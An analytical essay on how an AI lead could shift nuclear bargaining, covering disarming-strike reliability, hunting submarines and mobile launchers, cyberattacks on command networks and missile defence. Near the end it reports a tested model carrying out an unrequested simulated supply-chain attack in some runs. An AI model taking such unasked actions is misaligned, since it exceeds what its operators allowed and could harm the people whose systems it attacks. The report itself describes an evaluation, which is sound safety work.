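One argument for putting it near the top is that AI may soon determine how strong a country is. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects powerful AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A government that believed this could hardly agree to fall behind.

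Giving up AI would also weaken B in every later dispute. Suppose a long pause would cost B $1 trillion in lost growth and raise the chance that B eventually loses its nuclear deterrent, and its independence with it, from 5% to 25%. If B values its independence at $50 trillion, the extra 20 percentage points of risk cost it $10 trillion. The pause then costs B $11 trillion, and B would run an 11% risk of nuclear war to avoid it, more than twice the risk it would run for the large region.

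Some political reactions fit this view. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies slow AI development, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Such statements are partly posturing, but they make it hard to imagine either government giving up AI under pressure.

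The main counterargument is that B would still have its second strike, so A couldn't invade B or replace its government, however far ahead it was. B would give up growth and influence but not its survival. Limits on B's AI might also apply only to the very largest systems, leaving B free to use everything else.

Real pressure on AI programmes has also stayed well below the nuclear threshold. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, partly to slow Chinese AI. China has responded with trade measures and heavy investment in its own chip industry, not nuclear threats. Anthropic argues that the controls are the main reason Chinese companies can't keep up, and that tighter policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with those companies, so we should treat its estimate with some caution. Withholding chips is easier than making a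 rival stop, because A doesn't need B's agreement and B can still hope to catch up.

Giving up AI completely therefore probably belongs near the top of the table, while a narrow limit that also binds A could be much lower. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has urged the United States and China to start discussing how both could moderate the speed of AI development. But B could find even a mutual limit hard to accept if it locked in A's lead.

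B's willingness to limit its AI programme depends largely on how safe it thinks its nuclear weapons are. If B expects them to survive whatever A invents, the programme is mainly a source of wealth, and B might accept limits in return for enough compensation. If B fears that AI will one day expose its submarines and missiles, it needs its own AI to protect them. B is then likely to resist limits most strongly when A's lead looks most dangerous.

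### Paying instead of threatening

A could also offer B something in return. Suppose B gives up 0.2 of the disputed issue in exchange for AI-designed medicines and other benefits, which B values at 0.3 and A can supply at a loss of 0.02. B then gains 0.1 overall and A gains 0.18. If they split the total gain of 0.28 evenly, B would give up 0.16 instead of 0.2.

This calculation doesn't depend on A's chance of winning a war or on the costs of war, so the deal works even when A has no credible threat to fight. A lead in AI suits this kind of trade well, because once A has designed a medicine or written a program, supplying it to another country may cost very little.

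But B will make concessions only for things it can't soon produce itself. Say the benefits are worth 0.03 a year to B, so ten years of them are worth 0.3. If B could produce the same things after two years, A's offer would be worth only 0.06. A lead of one or two years might therefore win a temporary concession, but B would be foolish to give up territory in return.

B also has to trust that A will keep its side of the deal after pulling further ahead. If A is certain to deliver in the first year but has a 20% chance of stopping for good in each later year, ten years of benefits are worth only about 0.13 to B, less than the 0.2 it would give up. B should refuse if it thinks the yearly chance of A stopping is above about 9%.

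Libya's experience shows the risk of such deals. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. A state with a secure second strike is much better protected than Libya was, which should make it more willing to deal with a stronger country. But B couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over a late shipment of medicine, so its weapons wouldn't help it enforce most of the bargain.

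The two sides could reduce this problem by trading in small instalments, so that neither loses much if the other stops. This is harder with concessions that B can't take back, such as dismantling an AI programme. *Coercive Cooperation* suggests that states could rely less on trust if each could verify that the other's weapons were suited only to defence. That might reassure B that A won't attack it, but it wouldn't guarantee that A keeps sharing its technology.

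Governments may refuse to give up some claims, whatever they are offered. Fearon uses the Alaska purchase as an example of a deal over territory, but Russia's rulers did not depend on Alaska for their legitimacy. A Chinese leader who gave up the claim to Taiwan might not stay in power, so it is hard to see what medicines or economic growth would persuade the government to do so.

### Amodei's version of the bargain

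Amodei set out an early version of this idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries. He hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and against American interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

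Amodei has kept the basic plan since then. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a coalition that becomes more and more attractive to join and ideally includes the whole world. Members would share chips, the economic benefits of AI and military protection, and would deny chips to adversaries. Anthropic says democracies need a lead in AI to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". Neither explains how military superiority would extract those terms from a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

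Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he still backs restrictions on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

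This makes the offer less attractive to the rivals who most need persuading. Advanced chips would probably be more useful to China than almost anything else A might sell, but selling them would shrink the lead that gives A something to offer. Amodei's coalition would also require its members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. That might be a small concession for many countries, but China's leaders could see it as a threat to their hold on power. They would then have much the same reason to refuse as if A had demanded a new government.

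## How reliable must a disarming strike be before it creates leverage?

B's second strike limits what A, the AI leader, can demand, so A would gain a great deal if it could destroy B's nuclear weapons before B could use them. But a disarming strike might miss some weapons, and B could use those to destroy A's cities. Whether the threat of a strike gets A better terms depends on how likely the strike is to work and how much damage the surviving weapons could do.

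### Lowering A's costs but not B's

A better army raises p, A's chance of winning a conventional war. The ability to destroy B's nuclear forces lowers the cost of a nuclear war to A and leaves B's cost as high as ever. To see what this is worth, we can give the two states different nuclear costs, N_A and N_B, in the escalation-risk model, where r is the chance that a conventional war turns nuclear. This adds a third term to A's share under Nash bargaining:

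x = 0.5 + (1 − r)(p − 0.5) + r(N_B − N_A)/2

The new term is half the difference between the two sides' nuclear costs, multiplied by r, the chance of incurring them. Suppose r is 5% and each side's nuclear cost is ten times the value of the issue. If A cuts its own cost to one times the value, the new term becomes 0.05 × 9/2, or 0.225. With even odds in a conventional war, A's share then rises from 50% to 72.5%. To gain as much from a better army, A would have to raise p from 0.5 to about 0.74.

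If war is optional, only A's nuclear cost matters, not B's. In the earlier example, A held half the issue, had an 80% chance of winning a conventional war and would lose 0.1 in the fighting. With a nuclear cost of 10, its threat was credible only if r was below 1.9%. Cutting N_A to 1 raises that limit to 11.8%. At an r of 5%, the lower cost raises the value of war to A from 0.165 to 0.615, so B has to offer A 0.615 instead of leaving it with half. The two rules give different values for a higher p when war would be ruinous, but under both, A gains by making nuclear war less costly to itself.

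A would probably have to destroy much more than nine-tenths of B's warheads to cut its own losses by nine-tenths, because the first few to land do the most harm. Glaser and Fetter (2016) concluded that ten 200-kiloton warheads exploding over the centres of the ten largest American cities would all but end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. If B had 300 warheads and A destroyed 270, B would have 30 left, enough to hit each of A's ten largest cities three times.

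### When is a strike worth the gamble?

Suppose a successful strike would gain A a prize worth V, a failed one would cost it D, and the chance of success is s. On average the strike is worth sV − (1 − s)D. This is more than zero only if

s > D/(V + D)

| Cost of failure, as a multiple of the prize | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

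V is what A would gain beyond what it already has, minus what it would lose by succeeding, such as its alliances or the support of its own public. Those losses could be large. According to a simulation described in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*, even an accurate American attack on 20 Chinese missile silos could cause up to 11 million casualties. Pimpale thinks that more precise missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands. If A would still lose more than it gained from a successful strike, no success rate would be high enough.

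Once a strike is reliable enough to be worth threatening, small improvements matter enormously. Suppose A holds half the issue, a successful strike would give it the rest, and a failed one would cost it 100 times the whole issue. The strike is then worth s − 100(1 − s) to A:

- 0.495 when it is 99.5% reliable
- 0.596 when it is 99.6% reliable
- 0.899 when it is 99.9% reliable

If war is optional, a strike that is 99.5% reliable gains A nothing, because A would rather keep its half of the issue than fight. Above 99.5%, each additional 0.1 percentage points of reliability gains A about ten percentage points of the issue.

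These figures assume that A will be safe if it doesn't attack. Glaser and Fetter point out that in a severe crisis, a leader may be choosing between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a weaker retaliation. If A thinks there is a chance e that B will attack first and do damage D, the success rate A needs falls to D(1 − e)/(V + D). When D is 100 times V and e is 20%, the required rate drops from 99% to about 79%. A strike that would be reckless in peacetime could therefore look sensible in a crisis, which would make threatening one more credible.

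### How many warheads would survive?

A can destroy almost all of B's warheads and still be very likely to suffer retaliation. Suppose B has 300 warheads, and A has the same chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero | practically zero |
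| 99% | 3 | 4.9% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 99.6% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | over 99.9% |

If A has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, the chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, A's chance of missing any given warhead could be no more than about 1 in 30,000.

Missile defences would make this easier. If A has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead and shoots down 90% of those that survive, one in 1,000 gets through, which puts A in the 99.9% row. But the interceptors would have to work that well despite any decoys B launched with its warheads.

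The table is misleading in one respect, because warheads on the same submarine or missile tend to survive or be destroyed together. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Land-based missiles can also carry several. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counts 60 warheads on 12 of China's silo missiles and 84 on 28 of its mobile ones.

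Suppose B keeps 200 of its 300 warheads on one submarine and the other 100 on separate launchers, and A has a 99% chance of destroying the submarine and the same chance of destroying each launcher. On average, three warheads survive, the same as if all 300 were on separate launchers. But A now has 101 targets to destroy instead of 300, so its chance of destroying every warhead rises from 4.9% to 36%. There is also a 1% chance that the submarine escapes with all 200 of its warheads. If B instead put 100 warheads on each of three submarines, the average would again be three and A's chance of destroying them all would be 97%, but any failure would leave B with at least 100. A can therefore learn very little about its risk from the average number of surviving warheads.

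A's errors could also share a cause. If there is a 2% chance that B has found a way to fool the system A uses to track submarines, the strike can't be more than 98% reliable, however good A's missiles are. When the loss from failure would be 100 times the prize, that 2% chance is enough to rule out the strike.

### China's uncertain retaliation

China is a useful case because for decades its nuclear force was small and fairly easy to attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that retaliation was far from assured, and that China must therefore have a very low standard for what counts as an effective deterrent.

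The Arms Control Association's *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* (2025) gives a forecast for 2025 of how a U.S. attack on China's nuclear forces would turn out, from a model published in 2020 that appears to be Wu's. In that forecast, China has a more than 90% chance of landing at least one warhead on the American homeland if its forces are on full alert, and a 40% chance on an ordinary day. One likely reason for the difference is that China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime (Federation of American Scientists, *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, 2025).

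Even a 40% chance of retaliation can deter an attacker, because it leaves only a 60% chance of success. At those odds, attacking is worthwhile only if the loss from failure would be less than 1.5 times the gain from success. Against a force on full alert, the loss would have to be less than a ninth of the gain. It is hard to think of anything the United States wants from China that would be worth risking an American city for at those odds, so China's low standard seems fairly reasonable, at least for deterring a deliberate attack in peacetime.

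The forecast used estimates made before China's new missile silo fields were known, so the Arms Control Association thinks it probably understates China's ability to retaliate. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reruns Wu's model with the silos and finds that they help surprisingly little. Silos are easy to find, and an accurate American attack could be expected to destroy all of them today and all but two or three of their missiles in 2035. The silos would help much more if China could launch the missiles before American warheads arrived. At most 22 of China's mobile missile launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, would survive an attack in the 2030s, even if they were on high alert.

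Destroying every silo is also harder than destroying nearly every silo. Glaser and Fetter analysed an attack on about 20 Chinese missiles whose silos the United States had probably located. They were almost certain that at most two missiles would survive, but estimated a 55% to 95% chance of destroying them all. That chance would be at least 90% if the United States could quickly launch replacements for any of its own missiles that failed. The targets were fixed, and far fewer than the hundreds of launchers China has now.

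### Two cities or twenty

Some strategists think that A gains nothing unless it can prevent retaliation almost completely. The best-known statement of this view is from McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who thought real leaders would see the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as "a catastrophic blunder". *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) also cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. By the break-even formula, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack if the attacker would lose more than 19 times as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain.

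Supporters of damage limitation think this ignores how much worse a large attack would be than a small one. As Winter-Levy describes their view, losing 20 American cities would be far worse than losing two, so the ability to destroy most of a rival's weapons is valuable even if some would survive. He says damage limitation has long been US government policy, though it has less support among academics.

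Bundy could agree that losing 20 cities would be much worse than losing two. The two camps disagree about whether reducing the loss would make A more willing to risk it. Glaser and Fetter think Clark Clifford, then US secretary of defence, was probably wrong when he told President Johnson in a memorandum that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if a first strike and missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

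The argument for partial damage limitation is mainly about protecting allies. Suppose A threatens to use nuclear weapons if B attacks one of A's allies. B may doubt the threat, because B could respond by destroying A's cities. If A could first destroy most of B's weapons, B's response would do less harm and A's threat would be easier to believe. Glaser and Fetter accept this reasoning but think the effect is small if the remaining damage would still be far greater than what is at stake. They also argue that conventional forces can protect America's main allies in East Asia without damage limitation, and conclude that the United States should not try to preserve or enhance its damage-limitation capability.

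The Arms Control Association, which favours limits on nuclear weapons, adds that A can't control how much damage B's leaders think would deter A. Even if American planners thought they had reduced the threat to a tolerable level, China might not be convinced, or Xi Jinping might call their bluff under extreme stress.

I expect the answer depends on the kind of threat A makes. Suppose A values each of its cities at ten times the prize. A deliberate attack would not be worthwhile even if B were certain to destroy only two cities in retaliation rather than 20. But in brinkmanship, reducing the loss from 20 cities to two raises the highest risk of nuclear war A would accept from 0.5% to 4.8%. If B would accept a risk of up to 2%, B would now have to back down instead of A. Kroenig expected a larger arsenal to have this effect.

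Attacking B's weapons limits the damage to A only if A fires first. If B fired first in half of all accidental wars and destroyed 20 cities each time it did, A's average loss would be 11 cities instead of two, and A would accept a risk of no more than 0.9%. A would have to back down after all. Missile defences don't depend on A firing first, but if B did, they would face its whole arsenal rather than the few missiles that had survived an attack.

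It is also unclear how little damage would count as limited. Glaser and Fetter suggest a range of thresholds. At the lower end, ten warheads on ten cities might be enough to make communications, energy supplies and other essential systems collapse. The upper end is 40 equivalent megatons, which would kill about a fifth of Americans. Equivalent megatons account for the fact that a bomb twice as powerful does less than twice the damage. The usual formula raises each warhead's yield to the power of two-thirds, which would put the 30 Chinese warheads in the CSIS estimate at about 17 equivalent megatons. So whether the United States could meaningfully limit the damage from China in the 2030s depends on which end of the range is right.

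### Would leaders trust a strike they can't test?

A's decision depends on how likely its leaders think the strike is to succeed, and they would have very little evidence to go on. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% sure that an operation fails less than 1% of the time, and A could not rehearse a disarming strike against B's actual forces even once. A could test many of the parts, for example by tracking B's submarines for years and checking the results against other intelligence. But B might save its best decoys and evasive tactics for a war, so even a perfect peacetime record would leave some doubt.

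Even a small doubt of this kind can change the decision. Suppose an AI system estimates that a strike by A is 99.9% likely to succeed. A's president thinks there is a 95% chance that this estimate is right and a 5% chance that the system has missed something important, in which case the strike would have only a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of success is then about 97.4%. If the loss from failure would be 100 times the gain from success, the strike would be clearly worthwhile at 99.9% but clearly not at 97.4%.

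Nikita Lalwani asked on 80,000 Hours whether a president who heard that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty would simply believe it. Winter-Levy called acting on such a claim a huge gamble, since it would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Past hunts for mobile launchers would not reassure a president much. According to Wu, there is no evidence that 1,460 strikes against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 destroyed a single mobile launcher. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025, but by its own account, as reported by CSIS, it destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of the force. Both campaigns had success rates far below 99%, although they used conventional weapons, and nuclear weapons could destroy launchers without finding them so precisely.

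Leaders might also refuse to carry out a strike they expected to work. Winter-Levy writes that during the American nuclear monopoly, US leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and didn't want to be seen as the aggressors in another war. But according to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, American leaders did seriously consider first-strike options in the early Cold War. A leader who thought that B was about to attack, or that the opportunity to disarm B would soon disappear, might accept a much lower chance of success than one who felt safe.

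### Could B's fear be enough?

A might get concessions by threatening a strike that its leaders would never order, as long as B thought they might order it. In Fey and Ramsay's bluffing game, if B would lose 20 times the value of the issue in a war, it gives in when it sees even a 5% chance that A would fight. If B isn't sure that its weapons would survive a strike, and doesn't know how sure A is that they would, it could easily think the chance was that high.

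Pimpale goes further. He thinks the leverage from being able to disarm rivals could reshape the balance of power even if nobody used nuclear weapons. Wu discusses a similar argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who wrote in 2006 that the United States could disarm China and turn this ability into coercive power. Wu thinks they unreasonably assumed that American intelligence was perfect. But he also thinks it is too optimistic to say that any uncertainty will deter an attacker, because the chance of retaliation has to be high enough.

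Wu's main evidence is that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China during their 1969 border crisis. He finds that the United States and the Soviet Union first began to believe in the mid-1970s that China could retaliate, after China deployed a new missile, the DF-3. China's few weapons did not prevent the threats, though the Soviet Union got little more than talks out of the crisis.

The following decades don't suggest that fear alone gets good terms. According to Glaser and Fetter, the United States could until recently have destroyed the vast majority of China's small strategic nuclear force. Yet China kept its claim to Taiwan, and its weakness didn't lead it to make any obvious large concession. This is an imperfect test, because the United States doesn't seem to have openly threatened a disarming strike to get concessions, and Chinese leaders may not have thought it would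 attack. But it suggests that a large advantage may have little effect on what B will give up if A isn't prepared to use it.

B must also know that it is vulnerable before fear can give A leverage. Winter-Levy points out that if A used AI to get more out of intelligence it was already collecting, its rivals might not notice. A could then plan a surprise attack, but it couldn't use the capability in a negotiation without giving B some idea that it existed. The Arms Control Association similarly argues that cyberattacks and electronic warfare are hard to use as threats because an adversary that knows about them may find a way to counter them. Satellites and missile defences are much easier to see, and so easier to bargain with, but B would probably have years to respond while A built them.

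China seems worried about losing its ability to retaliate. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) describes recent Chinese writings that say non-nuclear weapons could undermine a country's nuclear deterrent. Cunningham and Fravel's *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) warned that American systems of this sort could put strong pressure on China to build more weapons or to adopt a policy of launching on warning. China had about 600 warheads by early 2025, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China may have other reasons for the build-up, such as prestige, but the Arms Control Association thinks it is at least partly meant to ensure that China can retaliate. If B has ten years to protect its weapons, it has little reason to concede anything because of what A might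 be able to do by then. B is much more likely to give in if A makes its demand before B can protect them.

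## Could AI make a nuclear rival's retaliatory forces vulnerable?

B's need to protect its weapons depends on whether AI could threaten them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that it could threaten all of them at once. On 80,000 Hours, they argued that AI would help an attacker with submarines, mobile launchers, missile defence and command networks, but that the other side could respond, often with cheap and simple measures. Pimpale thinks the cost of attacking nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have, and that a large lead in AI could remove this protection by the mid-2030s.

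### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other ways of detecting distant objects, so navies mainly find submarines by listening for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Winter-Levy recommends Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) on this question. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to hear, so they tend to stay in protected waters near home, called bastions, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can threaten any submarine hunting them.

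Stefanick works out how long a search of a bastion might take. Suppose B has five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea and A sends ten attack submarines to find them. Each travels at 10 km an hour and detects anything within 10 km, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. Even if A knew which fifth of the area each of B's submarines was in, and sent two attack submarines to each fifth, they would need about 63 days to cover everything. B's submarines can also move into water that A has already searched. The chance of having found any one of them after t days is therefore roughly

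1 − e^(−t/63)

This approaches 100% but never reaches it. By Stefanick's figures, A has about a 10% chance of finding all five within 60 days and a 77% chance within 180 days. By the same formula, a 99% chance would take about 390 days, so A would have to search about 390 times faster to get that chance in one day. These figures also assume that A has no false alarms and that B does not interfere.

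AI could speed up the search by picking out fainter sounds and by combining sonar with data from magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But a more sensitive detector gives more false alarms. Suppose A checks 10 million square kilometres every hour, one square kilometre at a time, and each check has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm. A would get about 100 false contacts an hour while looking for perhaps a dozen submarines. Stefanick points out that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power, so better AI can't always make up for a poor signal.

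Stefanick and Pimpale disagree most clearly about satellites. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes that submarines leave on the surface. He would add satellites with lidar, which uses laser pulses. He thinks lidar could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Stefanick agrees that radar can sometimes pick up a wake, but finds no evidence that it would reliably detect a slow, deep submarine. Lidar can't penetrate cloud, which typically covers 50% to 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, and any object ten metres across could cause a false contact.

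Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only some of the time, and that A would need underwater drones to follow it. Stefanick estimates that if each drone could signal to others up to 10 km away, A would need about 100,000 of them, spaced 10 km apart, to do this in 10 million square kilometres of open ocean, plus more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical.

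That judgement is partly about cost, which Pimpale expects AI to reduce. To use invented prices, 100,000 drones would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, but only $100 billion at $1 million each, which a superpower could afford. Stefanick also warns that a signal loud enough to travel 10 km could alert the submarine, and cheaper drones wouldn't solve that problem. If A halved the range to keep the drones quiet, it would need four times as many.

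B can use the same technology to protect its submarines, and this is easier near its own coast. If B's sensors find A's attack submarine at three times the rate at which that submarine finds B's, B has a 75% chance of finding A's first. B can play recordings of its own submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and Russia has been developing a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine. AI may help B more than A in these waters, since B can collect data there year-round.

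Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. He is most confident about American ones. The safety of Chinese and Russian submarines depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States is willing to divert from other jobs. The United States had about 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. But Stefanick treats AI mainly as a way to interpret sensor data and control drones. His forecast doesn't fully answer Pimpale because he doesn't consider what would happen if AI made the whole system much faster to design and cheaper to build.

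His search also begins after B's submarines have gone to sea. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, focuses on a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of B's submarines would be in port. A might then have to follow only a handful, each from the time it leaves harbour.

The United States did something like this during the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of water to reach the open ocean. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy knew how many Soviet missile submarines were in port and had an attack submarine following each one at sea. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green arguing that the Soviet Union was at times slow to adapt between the 1960s and the 1980s. The United States could never have disarmed it completely,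 but the episode shows that a nuclear power can leave a serious weakness in place for years.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks so that an attacker won't know where to aim. In a crisis, Russia would scatter its trucks across the countryside, where they would keep moving and stop only briefly to fire. Russia also protects them with a wide range of electronic warfare systems, according to *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022). Missile trucks can hide in tunnels or under bridges, and travel at night or under heavy cloud.

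AI could make a rival's retaliatory forces much easier to find. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A system trained on pictures of missile launchers, some of which China has paraded through Beijing, could search this material far faster than the analysts can.

Speed matters because a truck moves after someone has seen it. If it can travel at v km an hour in any direction, then after t hours it could be anywhere in an area of

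πv²t²

A truck travelling at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres an hour after it is sighted, but within only 314 after ten minutes. Real roads would make both areas smaller. Faster analysis can therefore help a great deal, but it doesn't shorten a missile's flight. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres even if A launches the moment it sights the truck, unless A can keep watching the truck and redirect the missile in flight.

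B has several ways to make the search harder. If its trucks drove twice as fast, A would have to search four times the area. Lalwani describes others from a paper by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys, and disabling satellites in a crisis so that launchers can move unseen. With 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys, for example, B would give A 500 targets to attack instead of 100.

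AI could also make decoys more convincing. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence survive. B could use AI to work out which movements, heat patterns and radio signals would best fool A's software. A's better AI might detect some of this deception, but A would have trouble knowing how much it had missed because it couldn't check its results against B's records.

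Pimpale argues that A wouldn't need to track the trucks in a surprise attack, because Russia and China keep them in garrisons in peacetime. If the trucks had already dispersed, he thinks radar satellites and AI could still find most of them. But he accepts that B could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

Experts were debating whether China's nuclear forces could survive an American attack well before the recent advances in AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018), some Western scholars had argued that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and some Chinese strategists agreed. If they were right, AI could make an existing weakness worse.

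Silos are easier to attack because they can't move or hide, and their thick concrete protects them less than it used to. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in 2017 that an American submarine-launched warhead had about an 80% chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from 9% in 1985. Two such warheads would have a 96% chance if their failures were independent. Most of the improvement came from better accuracy. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving its miss distance helps as much as making it eight times as powerful.

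Pimpale draws on their work to argue that future missiles could land within a few metres of their targets. This would let an attacker use smaller warheads, but the danger to silos doesn't depend on AI. B's main way to save its silo-based missiles is to launch them before the attack arrives.

### Command networks

A might also stop B from retaliating by blocking the order to launch. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the system's functions, including monitoring possible threats, planning how to use the weapons and carrying out decisions to launch. An attacker could try to interfere with any of these functions.

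States protect their nuclear command and communication systems by having several ways to do the same thing. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so using AI to find them wouldn't help an attacker much. Communication links use different frequencies and software, and some equipment may not be digital. AI could make mobile and airborne command posts easier to find, but Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to make a large difference, and the hardest to assess.

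Recent tests show that AI systems are getting better at cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, in 29.2% of runs the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

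These evaluations do not test nuclear command networks. An attacker would know much less about such a network than about ordinary software, and couldn't try out an attack on the real one without risking a war. It could practice on a copy, but the copy would only be as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the network. To be ready to strike at any moment, the attacker would also need to stay inside the network for a long time, which would give B more chances to detect it.

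A might not need to disable the network for long. Winter-Levy suggests a cyberattack could delay B's response while A destroyed B's weapons. Pimpale thinks missiles fired from submarines near B's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while B's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. He doubts A could hack B's warning systems outright, but thinks A could confuse B's leaders or make them less sure of what they were seeing.

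Even then, B might retaliate without an order from its leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make it less useful to cut communications, especially with submarines that A hasn't found.

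B could also introduce new weaknesses by adding AI to its command systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that AI and nuclear risks could become intertwined as these systems use more AI. Because the details of these systems are secret, outsiders can't usefully estimate the probability that a cyberattack would work.

### Missile defence

If some of B's missiles survived, A would have to shoot them down. They would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and usually arrive in less than 30 minutes. Pimpale says the United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping any given warhead. It would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads and would have only a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

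B can make missile defence harder by sending decoys alongside its warheads. AI might help A tell the two apart, predict where the warheads are going, and design lighter interceptors. But A would have to train its systems on data that B has good reason to hide or distort, for example by staging misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy points to the physicist Laura Grego's work on how this competition is likely to develop, and says most experts think it strongly favours the side firing the missiles. B could attack from unexpected directions, use missiles that manoeuvre, or target the defences themselves. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon, or a bomb smuggled into a port.

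The United States is trying to build a much larger system called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. Official cost estimates differ widely because they cover different things. When Donald Trump presented the plan in May 2025, he put the cost at $175 billion. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop one or two North Korean missiles. An unofficial estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute ranges from about $250 billion to $3.6 trillion, depending on what the system is meant to stop. Winter-Levy's figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years is close to the top of that range.

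Orbiting interceptors are an expensive defense partly because only a few are close enough to reach a given launch site at any moment. A 2025 study by the American Physical Society estimated that it would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 per missile, to try to stop ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession.

### Could AI reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

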